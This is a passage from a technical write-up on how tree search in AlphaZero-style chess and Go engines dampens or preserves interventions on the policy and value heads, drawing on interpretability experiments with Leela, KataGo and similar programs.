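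Visit shares are a much more sensitive readout of the policy change than the played move. A researcher who ran only the 1,000-visit search would see no effect on the played move, but B's share of the visits would still rise from 6% to 28%. In log-odds, the swap raises B's prior by 2.77 and its visit share by 2.7 at 10 visits and 1.8 at 1,000. Under the formula, the increase in visit share never falls below 1.39, the logarithm of 4, because in the long run the worse move's share is proportional to its prior.

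### Where the two effects cross

When the priors favor one move and the Qs favor the other, there is a budget at which the moves draw level. Both shares are then one half, so the formula gives k − Q = 2 · L · P for each move. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

Q gap = 2 · L · prior gap

For large N, L is close to c / √N, which gives

N ≈ (2 · c · prior gap / Q gap)²

In the example, this is (2 × 1.25 × 0.6 / 0.1)², or 225 visits. Using the exact L gives 221. With fewer than about 220 visits, the engine plays the move that the priors favor, and with more it plays the move with the higher Q.

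The crossover scales with the inverse square of the Q gap, so it varies widely between positions. With the same priors, it comes at about 9 visits for a gap of 0.5 and at more than 5,000 for a gap of 0.02. No single visit budget is therefore large for all positions, and an experiment that averages over many positions will usually mix some that are past their crossover with others that are not.

Visits to other moves delay the crossover. If the two moves each have a share s of the visits when their counts are equal, the 2 in the formula becomes 1/s. If each has a quarter of the visits at that point, the crossover comes at about 900 visits.

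Engine settings also shift the crossover. Leela's default c starts at 1.745 and grows slowly with the number of visits. If we ignore that growth, the crossover in the two-move example would be at about 435 visits. Leela also divides the policy's logits by a temperature of 1.359 before search uses them. *Engine parameters*, from Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), explains that this brings the priors closer together. Priors of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.73 and 0.27, which lowers the crossover to about 265 visits.

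The temperature also weakens any intervention on the policy. If steering changes the difference between two logits by 1, the difference used in search changes by 0.74. Sandmann and colleagues report policy probabilities without this temperature, so their figures aren't the priors Leela would use in a game.

### How closely real search follows the formula

In the two-move example, the formula is accurate to about one percentage point even at 10 visits. Applying the selection rule step by step with fixed Qs gives A nine visits and B one. With the extra visit for each move, B's share is 2/12, or 17%, compared with 16% from the formula. After the priors are swapped, B gets eight of the ten visits, and its share is 75%, compared with 74% from the formula.

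With more legal moves, visit shares can match the solution much less closely at small budgets. Grill and colleagues prove that if the solution stays fixed, no move's share of visits differs from it by more than (m − 1) / (m + N), where m is the number of legal moves and N is the number of visits. For 30 legal moves, this limit is 72 percentage points at 10 visits, which is too loose to be useful. It falls to 22 points at 100 visits and 3 points at 1,000.

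Their experiments fit this. They tested a version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, in which the exact solution replaced the visit shares in both search and training. With 5 iterations per move, this version did much better than ordinary MuZero on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions. The two became comparable from about 24 iterations. Visit counts therefore approximate the solution poorly when there are fewer visits than actions.

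Holding the Qs fixed is the bigger simplification, because they change in a real search and the visit counts respond with a delay. Suppose A has 470 visits and B has 30 when search finds a win below B. As B's Q rises, the formula's solution shifts towards B immediately, but B needs another 441 visits to become the most visited move. If the budget is 800 visits, only 300 remain, so the engine still plays A.

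Leela with its default settings wouldn't get that far, because its smart pruning ends the search once no other move can overtake the leader. At 500 visits, B could no longer catch up, even with the 300 that remained. A change in the values that shows up only deep in the tree can therefore affect Q without changing the played move. Recording the Q of each root move alongside its visits would reveal such cases. Turning smart pruning off also helps when comparing visit shares, since pruning stops visits to moves that have fallen too far behind.

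### Adding the same amount to every value

The pin experiments suggested that an intervention can shift the values of all moves together without changing their order. Such a shift doesn't change the move the engine plays at any search budget. If every Q rises by 0.3, k does too, so each difference k − Q stays the same, and so does every share.

The shift has to be equal in Q, though, and an intervention inside the network rarely guarantees that. One reason is the tanh at the end of AlphaZero's value head. Suppose the tanh's input is 0.2 for the positions after A and 0.1 for those after B, giving Qs of 0.197 and 0.100. If an intervention adds 2 to that input for every position, the Qs become 0.976 and 0.970. A still has the higher Q, but the gap has shrunk from 0.098 to 0.005.

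With a prior gap of 0.6 in B's favor, the crossover rises from about 235 visits to about 80,000. A search of 1,000 visits would play A before the intervention and B afterwards, even though the intervention changed neither the priors nor which move had the higher value. It raised the network's values so much that the remaining differences between them were too small to outweigh the priors. The same intervention would have almost no effect on the played move if A also had the higher prior.

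This problem affects MuZero's search less than AlphaZero's or Leela's, which use the Qs as they are. As Grill and colleagues describe, MuZero subtracts the lowest Q in the tree from each Q and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest. This cancels any shift or change of scale common to all the Qs.

Finished games are another exception, because search scores them by their exact results, which no intervention on the network can change. Suppose move A leads to positions that the network values at +0.1 and move B forces a draw by repetition, worth exactly 0. If an intervention lowers all the network's values by 0.2 from the root player's viewpoint, A falls to −0.1 and B stays at 0, so with enough visits the engine switches to the draw.

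### Moves that search has not tried

A common shift also fails to cancel if it doesn't reach unvisited moves. These moves have a placeholder Q, which programmers call the first-play urgency. According to Leela Chess Zero's primer, AlphaZero sets it to 0, the value of a draw.

Suppose move A has a prior of 0.99 and a Q of +0.2, and move B has a prior of 0.01 and no visits. With c = 1.25 and a placeholder Q of 0 for unvisited moves, B gets its first visit after about 430 visits to A. If all the network's values are lowered by 0.4, A's Q becomes −0.2 but B's placeholder is still 0. B then looks better than A until search has tried it, so it gets its first visit after only 22 visits to A.

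*What the FPU?* (2024), a blog post by a programmer who built an AlphaZero-style system for five in a row, describes this effect in practice. The second player is at a disadvantage in that game, and in the early positions where this player was to move, hundreds of moves had very few visits, usually just one. The post estimates that search wasted more than 200 of its 400 to 800 visits on implausible moves in such positions, although the program still played well.

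An intervention that makes the network pessimistic can therefore waste part of the search budget. Fewer visits remain for the serious moves, so the played move may depend more on the priors, as it would with a smaller budget.

Other engines tie the placeholder to the value of the current position. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper on the Go program KataGo, gives the formula

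placeholder = value of the current position − 0.2 · √(sum of the priors of the moves already tried)

Leela's default is similar, with a reduction size of 0.33. The value being reduced is the average of all evaluations so far, so it shifts along with the Qs, and a common shift cancels almost completely. In the example, KataGo's formula puts the placeholder about 0.2 below A's Q both before and after the intervention, and B gets its first visit after about 430 visits in both cases.

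The placeholder also limits the rule that a policy change matters only at small budgets, because that rule assumes search has evaluated both moves. If B wins but has no visits, its Q is still the placeholder, and its prior determines when search first visits it. The following table keeps the placeholder 0.2 below A's Q and varies B's prior.

| Prior of B | Visits to A before search first tries B |
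|---|---|
| 12% | 12 |
| 1% | about 430 |
| 0.1% | about 27,600 |

An intervention that cuts a winning move's prior from 12% to 1% delays its discovery by a few hundred visits, which matters little in a long search. A cut to 0.1% could prevent a search of 10,000 visits from finding the move. Leela's policy temperature partly protects against this by raising a prior of 0.1% to about 0.6%, so the search first tries the move within 1,000 visits.

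Sandmann and colleagues report that in the self-play searches that generated Leela's training data, unvisited root moves had a placeholder value of 1, the value of a certain win. In practice, search therefore evaluated every root move at least once, however low its prior. An intervention on the policy can thus have a more lasting effect in a match than in a training search.

### A bias towards White or towards the side to move

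Whether a shift in value is the same for every move depends on which player's viewpoint it follows. If White is to move at the root and an intervention raises the network's evaluation for White by 0.2 in every position, all of White's moves gain 0.2 and the shift cancels when the search compares them. It also cancels deeper in the tree where Black is to move, because all of Black's moves lose 0.2.

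An intervention may instead favor whichever side is to move. Adding a direction for "my king is safe" at every position in the search could have this effect, because the network processes each position from the viewpoint of the player to move. White would then look better off on White's turns, and Black on Black's turns.

Suppose the bias adds d to the value for the player to move. The first evaluation below a root move is of the position right after it, where the opponent is to move, so the bias lowers the root move's Q by d. The second evaluation is usually one ply deeper, where the root player is to move again, so it is shifted by +d and the average shift becomes zero. After a third evaluation, the average shift is −d/3 if search went one ply deeper, or +d/3 if it tried another reply. In a large subtree, the positive and negative shifts mostly cancel.

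A positive d therefore penalizes barely explored moves and a negative d favors them, with little effect on well-explored moves. In the original two-move example, suppose B has one visit and A has all the others. Without a bias, B gets its second visit after 11 visits in total. With d = 0.2 this happens after 19 visits, and with d = −0.2 after 7. The bias changes how widely the search explores, and it has the most influence where many moves have only one or two visits.

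Because of the sign change, adding Sandmann and colleagues' vector for own king safety at every position in the search would not test how Leela plays when it rates White's king as safer. One option is to add that vector when White is to move and the vector for the opponent's king safety when Black is to move. The two vectors may differ in strength, which would leave a small bias that alternates with the side to move.

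Leela has a built-in setting that favors one color, the draw score, which changes what a draw is worth to White. At −1, a draw is worth no more to White than a loss. Even this setting doesn't shift the value of every move by the same amount, because its effect depends on how likely a draw is. For example, a move with a 40% chance of a win, 30% of a draw and 30% of a loss has a Q of 0.1, and so does a move with chances of 10%, 90% and 0%. With a draw score of −0.5, the first falls to −0.05 and the second to −0.35. An intervention that lowered the network's evaluation of positions likely to be drawn would similarly favor sharp moves over quiet ones.

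### Intervening at the root or at every position

A researcher can change the activations only when the network processes the root position, or every time search runs the network.

| Where the researcher intervenes | Change in the policy | Change in the value |
|---|---|---|
| Root only | Alters the root priors, so it matters mainly below the crossover | Can affect only the placeholder for untried root moves |
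| Every position | Alters the root priors and also which replies search explores | Alters the Qs, so it matters mainly above the crossover |

In AlphaZero, the placeholder value for untried moves is 0, so changing V only at the root has no effect on the search. Leela computes the placeholder from the root's average evaluation, which includes V. If an intervention raises V by 0.4, the average is 0.2 higher after one further evaluation and 0.04 higher after nine, so the search rates untried moves slightly higher for a few visits before the effect fades. If a root-only intervention changes V but not the played move, that is therefore not evidence that the value head's use of the concept is irrelevant to play.

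Changing the policy only at the root gives a much cleaner test. This corresponds to swapping the priors in the two-move table, since the network evaluates all later positions normally. The Qs can still differ slightly between the modified and unmodified searches because a move with more visits has a better-explored subtree.

When the researcher intervenes at every position, even a change that affects only the policy can alter the Q values. Suppose the opponent has two replies to move A. A is worth +0.3 to the root player after the weak reply and −0.1 after the strong one. A's Q is the average of these two values, weighted by how often search visits each reply, which depends on the opponent's priors. The formula gives the following values for Q when c = 1.25 and the first evaluation of the position after A is left out.

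| Visits below A | Strong reply has a prior of 25% | Strong reply has a prior of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.08 | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

At 10 visits, changing the opponent's priors lowers A's Q by 0.13, which is more than the Q gap in the two-move example. At 1,000 visits the difference is only 0.02, because search has found the strong reply with either set of priors. The effect of a policy change on Q therefore also shrinks as the search budget grows, but the size of the effect depends on the visits below that move, not on the total. If a root move gets only 20 of a search's 2,000 visits, its Q still depends heavily on the priors below it.

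Taking Leela's policy from the next-to-last layer changes the priors throughout the tree in this way. As expected, the gap between this version's solve rates and those of the ordinary engine narrows as the search budget grows.

Of the four changes, only a change in the values at every position can keep influencing the played move as the search budget grows, and only if it changes the values of some moves relative to others. Steering adds the same vector at every position, so it may shift all the values by a similar amount, and much of that shift cancels when the search compares moves. Ablation removes the concept's contribution at each position, which can vary from move to move.

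Suppose the network values the positions after move A at 0.2 and those after move B at 0.1. King safety contributes +0.15 after A, which brings the king to safety, and −0.05 after B, which exposes it. Steering that lowers both values by 0.1 leaves A ahead by the same margin. Ablating king safety changes the values to 0.05 for A and 0.15 for B, so with enough visits the engine plays B. A researcher who only steered could conclude that king safety has no lasting effect on play, even though ablating it changes the move played.

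An experiment that intervenes at every position in the search also has to make sure that no old evaluations are reused. Lc0 caches up to two million network evaluations by default. If the researcher runs the ordinary search first and then switches on the intervention in the same session, the engine may reuse old evaluations for some positions and compute modified ones for others. The values would then shift for some moves and not others, which can change the move played. Clearing the cache and the search tree before each run prevents this.

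## What happens to such changes in experiments with real search?

A change in the policy alone loses most of its effect on the played move within a few dozen nodes of search, at least in chess puzzles. In the cleanest test, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's search with the normal network and with the altered version whose policy head takes its input from the next-to-last layer. Both versions give any position the same V, so only the priors differ.

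### One engine, two policies

The researchers ran both versions on all the forgotten and solved puzzles, using Leela's default settings and a separate search for each budget. They counted a puzzle as solved if the engine played the first move of the solution.

| Nodes | Forgotten, normal policy | Forgotten, altered policy | Difference (points) | Solved, normal policy | Solved, altered policy | Difference (points) |
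|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | +43.7 | 100.0% | 76.7% | −23.3 |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | +21.6 | 99.98% | 98.6% | −1.4 |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | +8.1 | >99.99% | 99.6% | −0.4 |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | +2.8 | >99.99% | 99.9% | −0.1 |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | +0.8 | 100.0% | 99.97% | −0.03 |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | +0.2 | 100.0% | 99.99% | −0.01 |

The table shows that search removes most of the effect of a policy change, whether the change helps or harms. It doesn't show which version is the better engine, because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the normal policy gets them right. That sorting is also why the normal policy starts at 0% and 100%.

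The harm on solved puzzles disappears faster than the benefit on forgotten ones, which may be because search starts from different priors. On solved puzzles, the altered policy still gives the solution a median probability of 46.9%, so search needs little time to put it first. On forgotten puzzles, the normal policy gives the solution a median probability of only 15.9%, so search needs longer.

The difference on forgotten puzzles shrinks partly because few unsolved puzzles remain at large budgets. At 32 nodes, the altered policy cuts the share of unsolved puzzles from 21.7% to 13.6%, a reduction of 37%. At 800 nodes, it cuts the share from 2.2% to 1.4%, almost the same proportion. The reduction falls to roughly a fifth only at 2,048 nodes.

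Between 8 and 128 nodes, the altered version needs less than half as many nodes as the normal version to reach the same solve rate, even where their solve rates at equal budgets are only a few points apart. The normal version needs about 27 nodes to match the altered version's solve rate at 8, about 70 to match its rate at 32, and about 310 to match its rate at 128. These estimates come from interpolating between the budgets on a logarithmic scale.

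Puzzles are easy for search because the solution wins and the alternatives usually don't. The formula for visit shares implies that the priors keep their influence much longer when two moves have similar values. The same policy change could then alter the played move even after thousands of nodes, though the choice would matter less to the result.

The experiment also changes much more than one concept. The last layer makes the policy more cautious, but it has many other effects, and the policy is about 600 Elo points weaker without it. These solve rates show what search does to a policy change of this size, but they don't isolate the effect of a preference for safety.

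### A case where search enlarged a difference

In *When Search Teaches Style* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues changed the priors only at the root. They trained small AlphaZero programs on 9×9 Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, and on 19×19 Go. A rule-based module identified urgent moves at the root, such as blocking a row of five or rescuing stones from capture. It either raised the priors of these moves or, in its strict mode, removed all other moves when an urgent one existed. It had no access to the value head or to priors deeper in the tree.

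With the network unchanged and 32 simulations per move, switching on the strict mode raised the share of correct defenses from 13.8% to 100% in Gomoku and from 0.6% to 99.4% in Go. The module's design makes this result almost automatic, because search can't override a policy change that leaves it no alternatives.

The programs trained with the module are more informative because Li and colleagues also tested them with the module switched off, so any difference had to come from the network.

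| Game | Module during training | Prior on urgent moves | Visits to urgent moves | Correct defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | Off | 2.5% | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Gomoku | Raised priors | 3.3% | 10.4% | 26.5% |
| Gomoku | Strict | 3.4% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| Go | Off | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Go | Raised priors | 21.5% | 23.1% | 31.6% |
| Go | Strict | 24.0% | 24.3% | 33.8% |

In Gomoku, a difference of less than one point in the priors grew to about five points in the visits, and the program found nearly twice as many defenses. In Go, the visits stayed close to the priors. A 19×19 Go board can have more than 300 legal moves, compared with at most 81 in Gomoku, so 32 simulations leave most Go moves untried and the values can do little to correct the policy.

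But the larger difference in Gomoku may come from the value heads rather than the policy. Each program learned from its own games, so the value heads differ too, and a better one could have led search to the same defenses. Sandmann and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the value head fixed.

### Would more search have taught the policy the right move?

Leela's policy head learns to predict search, so when it fails on forgotten puzzles, it might be accurately predicting a search that also fails. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on each puzzle with the settings used to generate the network's training data. The search stopped once further visits barely changed the visit shares, which took a median of 861 visits on forgotten puzzles.

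The solution was the most visited move in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles and had the highest Q in 99.5%. The researchers then scored each layer's policy against the moves' visit shares using the policy head's training loss, where lower is better.

| Puzzles | Loss, next-to-last layer | Loss, final layer | Next-to-last layer is closer to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 1.716 | 2.223 | 77.5% of puzzles |
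| Solved | 1.026 | 0.523 | 7.3% of puzzles |

On forgotten puzzles, the last layer usually moves the policy away from what would have been its training target. Search corrects the mistake during play, but the policy could not have learned from this correction if, as seems likely, such positions never came up in training.

This search also found more solutions than the default engine did with 2,048 nodes (99.4% against 99.1%), although it usually used less than half as many visits. Several of its settings reduce the priors' influence at the root. It evaluates every root move at least once in practice, adds noise to the root priors, uses a slightly higher policy temperature and doesn't use smart pruning. However, its c is larger at the root, which gives the priors more weight. The experiment doesn't test these settings separately, but together they probably explain much of the difference. How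 quickly a policy change fades therefore depends on the engine's configuration as well as its search budget.

### When the values are wrong

The self-play search missed the solution in 49 forgotten puzzles, and Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in all 49. In most of them, the value head rates the position after the solution as lost, so search gives that move few visits. A low prior can't fully explain these misses, because search tried every root move.

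These 49 puzzles fit the prediction that errors in the values outlast errors in the policy, but they can't show how often that happens because they are only the puzzles that search failed to solve. In others, the value head may have made the same mistake at first and search may have recovered by looking deeper. The researchers also didn't change any values in this experiment, so the puzzles show how the normal network behaves.

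The two-policy experiment contains a similar hint. The altered version failed 38 forgotten puzzles at every budget, but its solve rate at 2,048 nodes, the largest budget, implies about 60 failures. It must therefore have solved about 20 puzzles with a smaller budget and then missed them with the largest. One explanation is that a favorable prior led the engine to the right move at first and misleading values later drew it away, but the published totals don't confirm this.

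Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, changed the values during search. They trained a network that has no policy head and predicts only the value of a position. It learns from its own estimates instead of final results. Its target for a position is the value of the best position the player can reach in one move.

They then put the new value function into MiniZero, an AlphaZero-style program, without changing its priors or number of simulations. This is the reverse of the test on Leela, because the policy stays fixed and the value changes in every position that search evaluates. The new values made MiniZero stronger in their experiments on Othello and 9×9 Go.

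The new values came from a separately trained network, so the experiment is even less like changing a single concept. It shows that values can affect play when the priors stay the same. It doesn't show that their influence grows with more search, because it used only one budget, 200 simulations per move.

A constant error in the values doesn't change which move is best, so Boige and colleagues measured the quality of the chosen moves separately from the accuracy of the values. They used Connect Four and other games where the right answers are known.

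The Tic-Tac-Toe program that Grupen and colleagues studied played optimally with search despite its value errors. In such a short game, search can often reach the end and use exact results, whereas a chess engine usually has to rely on the network's estimates.

### Could an engine do without one of its heads?

Neumann and Gros write that replacing AlphaZero's value head with a random function would make its play almost random, while replacing the policy head with equal priors would only somewhat weaken it. They argue that the prior affects only the exploration bonus, which vanishes as search grows, while the values determine Q. They present this as an intuitive explanation, not an experimental result.

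The claim about the value head is probably too strong for a program with a good policy. If V were zero in every position, all moves would have the same Q, apart from those that lead to finished games, and the formula for visit shares would give each move a share equal to its prior. The engine would then play the policy's preferred move, which in Leela's case is often a good one.

Random values would do more damage than zeros, because some moves would get a high Q by luck. These errors would partly average out with more visits. If they are independent and search simply averages them, their effect on Q shrinks at about the same rate as the weight of the priors, one over the square root of the number of visits, so more search would not remove the policy's influence. Real search doesn't average evenly, since it returns to moves that have done well, so only an experiment could show how random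 the play would become.

The claim about the policy head has better support, at least in small games. Boige and colleagues' network can choose a move by evaluating every position one move ahead, without priors or tree search. In Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, this was competitive with AlphaZero-style search. Neumann and Gros's programs run 300 simulations per move, and Connect Four never has more than seven legal moves, so equal priors would still leave more than 40 visits for each. A chess engine with 32 nodes and 30 legal moves would have about one visit for each move, so equal priors would probably hurt it much more.

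### Adding stones to a Go board

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, changed the board instead of the network. They added one or two stones to positions from Go games, in places where the stones made almost no difference to the outcome. The Go program KataGo, with 800 simulations, acted as the judge of this. The researchers then looked for positions where the extra stones caused a large error, and used separate tests for the two outputs:

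- A value attack succeeded if the program's estimated chance of winning was roughly right before the change and wrong by at least 50 percentage points afterwards.
- A policy attack succeeded if the program chose a sound move before the change and one that cost at least 50 points afterwards.

When four Go programs used their networks without search, two stones were enough for a value attack in 98% to 100% of games and a policy attack in 92% to 97%. A game counted as a success if the researchers found at least one position in it where the attack worked. They then attacked KataGo while it used different amounts of search, on 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games.

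| Simulations | Value attack, one stone | Value attack, up to two | Policy attack, one stone | Policy attack, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

A few simulations did little to protect the program, and one-stone policy attacks worked slightly more often with 5 or 10 simulations than without search. At 50 simulations, one stone could still cause a large value error in 10 games but a losing move in only 4. With up to two stones, there were large value errors in 11 games and losing moves in 13. The sample is too small to show that either kind of error persists through more search than the other.

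The researchers also looked for new stones at each budget, so the table shows how often some harmful change exists, not whether a change that fools the network still fools the program once it searches. Harmful changes did become harder to find, with the average number of attempts in a value attack rising from about 1,000 without search to about 76,000 with 50 simulations.

In one example from Lan and colleagues, two added stones make KataGo save four of its own stones instead of capturing a much larger group. Fifty simulations don't correct the mistake, which they attribute to the capturing move's very low prior. They found that policy attacks often work because the network relies too heavily on the most recent move, and the added stones look like recent moves. When they changed the network's input to show a different move as the last one, it chose the capture even without search. Deeper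 in the tree, the most recent moves come from the search, so this error should mostly affect priors near the root.

An added stone stays on the board in most of the positions that search evaluates, so it can affect both heads throughout the tree. In that respect, these attacks are more like steering at every position than the policy swap in Leela is. But the stones don't correspond to any particular concept, and the results are for KataGo as it was in 2022.

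### Steering a concept during search

No one appears to have published a study that steers a concept at every position of a search and records both heads' outputs and the move played. Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela without search and, separately, searched with a different policy.

The normal engine's results with search limit how much steering could help. The steered policy solved 71.7% of forgotten puzzles without search, but the normal engine already finds the first move in 78.3% of them with 32 nodes. Perfect steering could add at most 21.7 percentage points at that budget and 0.9 at 2,048 nodes.

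The possible harm has no such limit. Steering changes the trunk, so it could also change V in every position that search evaluates, and the engine might then reject winning moves it normally finds. The policy swap couldn't cause this kind of harm because it didn't change the value head, so its small losses on solved puzzles don't show that steering would be equally safe.

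## Which output shows that a concept is used?

A concept can be "used" in several senses, and each needs a different output as evidence. The concept may affect the network's forecast of the result, the moves the network suggests, or the moves the engine plays, or it may help the engine win games.

| Claim about the concept | Readout | Where to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| It informs the forecast | V | The position that the network evaluates |
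| It suggests moves | The policy's probabilities | The position where the engine has to move |
| It affects the engine's choices | The played move at a stated search budget | Every position that search evaluates |
| It matters for winning | Results against a stated opponent | Every position of every search |

An intervention that changes game results must have changed some played moves, and so must have changed V or the priors in at least one position that search evaluated. But a change in V or the priors may not change the move played, because V can fall equally for all moves and search can still select the same move when the priors change. A new move may also be as good as the old one and leave the result unchanged. A change in results is good evidence that the intervention had some effect, but poor evidence of what the effect was, because almost any damage to a network makes it lose more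 games.

### V

V is the closest equivalent to older engines' position score, which included king safety as an explicit term. V also feeds into the Q values, which have the more lasting influence on a long search.

McGrath and colleagues chose V when they asked how AlphaZero's evaluation relates to human concepts. They took six of Stockfish 8's scores (material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space), divided each by its standard deviation, and fitted the formula

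predicted V = tanh(w₁·c₁ + … + w₆·c₆ + b)

to the value head's output on 100,000 positions. Each c is one of the scores, and its weight w shows how strongly it predicts V. They repeated this for versions of the network from different stages of training. Material gained weight first, at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. When they used only piece counts, the weights settled near the values that chess books give for the pieces.

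The paper describes concepts as "used" once they gain weight in the regression, but this analysis involves no intervention. Stockfish computes the concept scores from the board, so only the final output, V, comes from the network. If the value head relied only on the number of enemy pieces near the king, king safety would still get a weight, because the two are usually correlated. The regression shows that V varies with king safety, but not that the network uses a representation of king safety to compute V.

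McGrath and colleagues explain that changing the board can't easily show whether the network uses a concept, because changing one concept can also change another. For example, if a queen is pinned to its own king, moving it out of danger exposes the king to check. Changing the activations avoids this problem, but it may put the network in a state that no real position produces, and the later layers may then compute nonsense.

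Even a well-controlled effect on V does not show whether the concept affects any choice of move. To find out, a researcher also has to measure V after each candidate move.

### The policy

The policy is the output that directly concerns moves, and one run of the network is enough to measure it.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues measured how much patching a square lowered the log-odds of the best move in puzzles that Leela solves. Patching the destination square of the player's second move in the winning line in layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest drop from patching any of 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

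This is good evidence that information stored on that square affects the policy. It doesn't show how often the preferred move changes, since the same drop would take a move from 95% only to 74%, leaving it the preferred move. The puzzles would also be a poor choice for comparing the two heads, because the researchers selected altered boards that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move, which favors the policy.

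*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applies the same measure to winning lines of up to seven moves. It also tests puzzles with two promising lines, where disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose the other. Correctly predicting which move gains probability is stronger evidence than a drop in the best move's probability, which almost any damage causes.

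*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) uses the policy as both the tuning target and the readout. It tunes interventions in a Leela network to maximise the probability of the listed solution in puzzles with forks, pins and skewers (attacks on two pieces in a line). Because the target is a probability, a gain of one unit of log-odds raises it much more at 50% than at 1%. These interventions aren't a fair test of which head uses a concept, because they are tuned for their effect on the policy and not for their effect on V.

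The main objection to relying on the policy is that an engine that searches uses the policy's probabilities only as a starting point for its search. Experiments that measure only the policy can show that a concept affects these probabilities, but not that it affects the moves the engine plays.

### The played move

The played move reflects everything the deployed engine does, so it is the natural readout for claims about the engine's choices. But it hides small effects, depends on the search budget, and doesn't show which head, policy or value, was responsible. Without an intervention, it also can't show whether the move came from the network's knowledge or from search.

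Experiments on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, illustrate this last problem. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested whether an AlphaZero program represents and uses common patterns. One is the bridge, two stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other and stay connected. The researchers used probes to test whether the network represents each pattern. To test whether the program uses it, they built 100 boards for each pattern where the program had to respond correctly to win.

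They ran these tests at 21 stages of training, both with search and with the policy alone. The program with search began to pass the tests earlier than the policy alone did, and play began to improve before the probe results did. Search can apparently find the right reply by calculation before the network represents the pattern in an accessible form. A move that fits a concept is therefore not enough to show that the network uses a representation of it.

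Lovering and colleagues regard passing the tests for a concept as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the program has it. But at the end of training, the program still filled dead cells, which can't affect the outcome, in about 25% of the relevant tests. The researchers suggest that it has no reason to avoid a wasted move when the result stays the same. If so, the program may fail a test even though it has the concept, which casts doubt on whether passing is necessary.

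Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used search to find concepts. They compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that had clearly lower values or fewer visits, and looked for a sparse vector that matched the activations along the preferred line better than those along the inferior ones. Because search uses both the policy and value heads, this method can find concepts that affect play through either.

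To select useful concepts, the researchers tested whether a student network could learn them. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same top move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They trained it to match the final version's policy on positions that exemplify the concept, then counted how often the two agreed on new examples. This student improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines for positions that exemplify such concepts also improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

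Teaching shows that the positions have something in common that a student can learn. It doesn't show that AlphaZero's own moves depend on the vector, which might only label positions where a certain plan works. Schut and colleagues tested causation by mixing concept vectors into the activations and counting how often the policy's top move solved a puzzle on the concept's theme. Vectors that captured their concept well raised this count. But they used themes from an existing puzzle collection, not the newly discovered concepts, and recorded only the policy.

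Their probing also found that Stockfish's concepts could be read about equally well in both heads, so being able to read a concept in a head doesn't show that the head uses it. The concept vectors ranked pairs of new positions correctly 75% of the time in the value head's first layer and 77% of the time in the policy head's first layer, compared with about 50% for guessing.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) extended the search-based approach to Leela and found features that seemed to represent piece safety and rook threats. The evidence came from inspecting positions and from a probe that identified positions from the better lines with only 58% precision. Without an intervention, this evidence doesn't establish that the features affect search.

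### Game results

Game results are the right test of whether a concept matters for winning, and a high rate of changed moves is a poor substitute. For example, *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) sorted positions from 7×7 Go into 64 groups according to a network's activations, called each group a concept, and trained a policy that receives only the group's number. Replacing that number with another changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials.

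Pravetz then measured the importance of each concept by having the program play a random legal move whenever that concept came up. Without this change, the program won every game against GnuGo, a traditional Go program.

| Concept | Share of positions | Win rate after ablation | Loss (points) | Loss per point of frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% | 48.2 | 3.1 |
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% | 9.4 | 0.3 |
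| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% | 9.4 | 1.5 |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% | 7.2 | 1.6 |

The program lost only 9.4 points from the intervention on C47, the most frequent concept, but 48.2 points from the intervention on C16, which was active less than half as often. How often a concept is active is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters for winning.

The comparison with the 69.4% needs more care, because one experiment substituted another concept's move while the other substituted a random move. The 69.4% is also an average over many concepts, so it doesn't show how often the move changed for C16 or C47. And the policy receives only the group number, so the override test mostly measures how often two groups have different moves.

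Playing random moves measures how much a bad move matters in those positions. C16 may contain the critical moments of the game, whatever its activations represent. The opponent was also easy to exploit. Another program in the same paper put every position it met into one group, so it always favored the same action, and it still won 98% of its games.

Game results are also noisy. If half of the games are draws and the rest split evenly between wins and losses, estimating the average score to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 4,800 independent games. An intervention that makes a visible difference in a few positions may therefore have no measurable effect on the result of a short match.

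### Does this make "used" too easy to satisfy?

If an effect on any of four readouts can count as use, almost any representation might count as used. For example, even a policy trained on 64 arbitrary groups of positions could pass the override test in *Prism*, as long as it had learned different moves for different groups.

Running more tests also makes a false positive more likely. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, testing four readouts gives about a 19% chance of at least one, and testing the same four at 15 layers raises that to about 95%.

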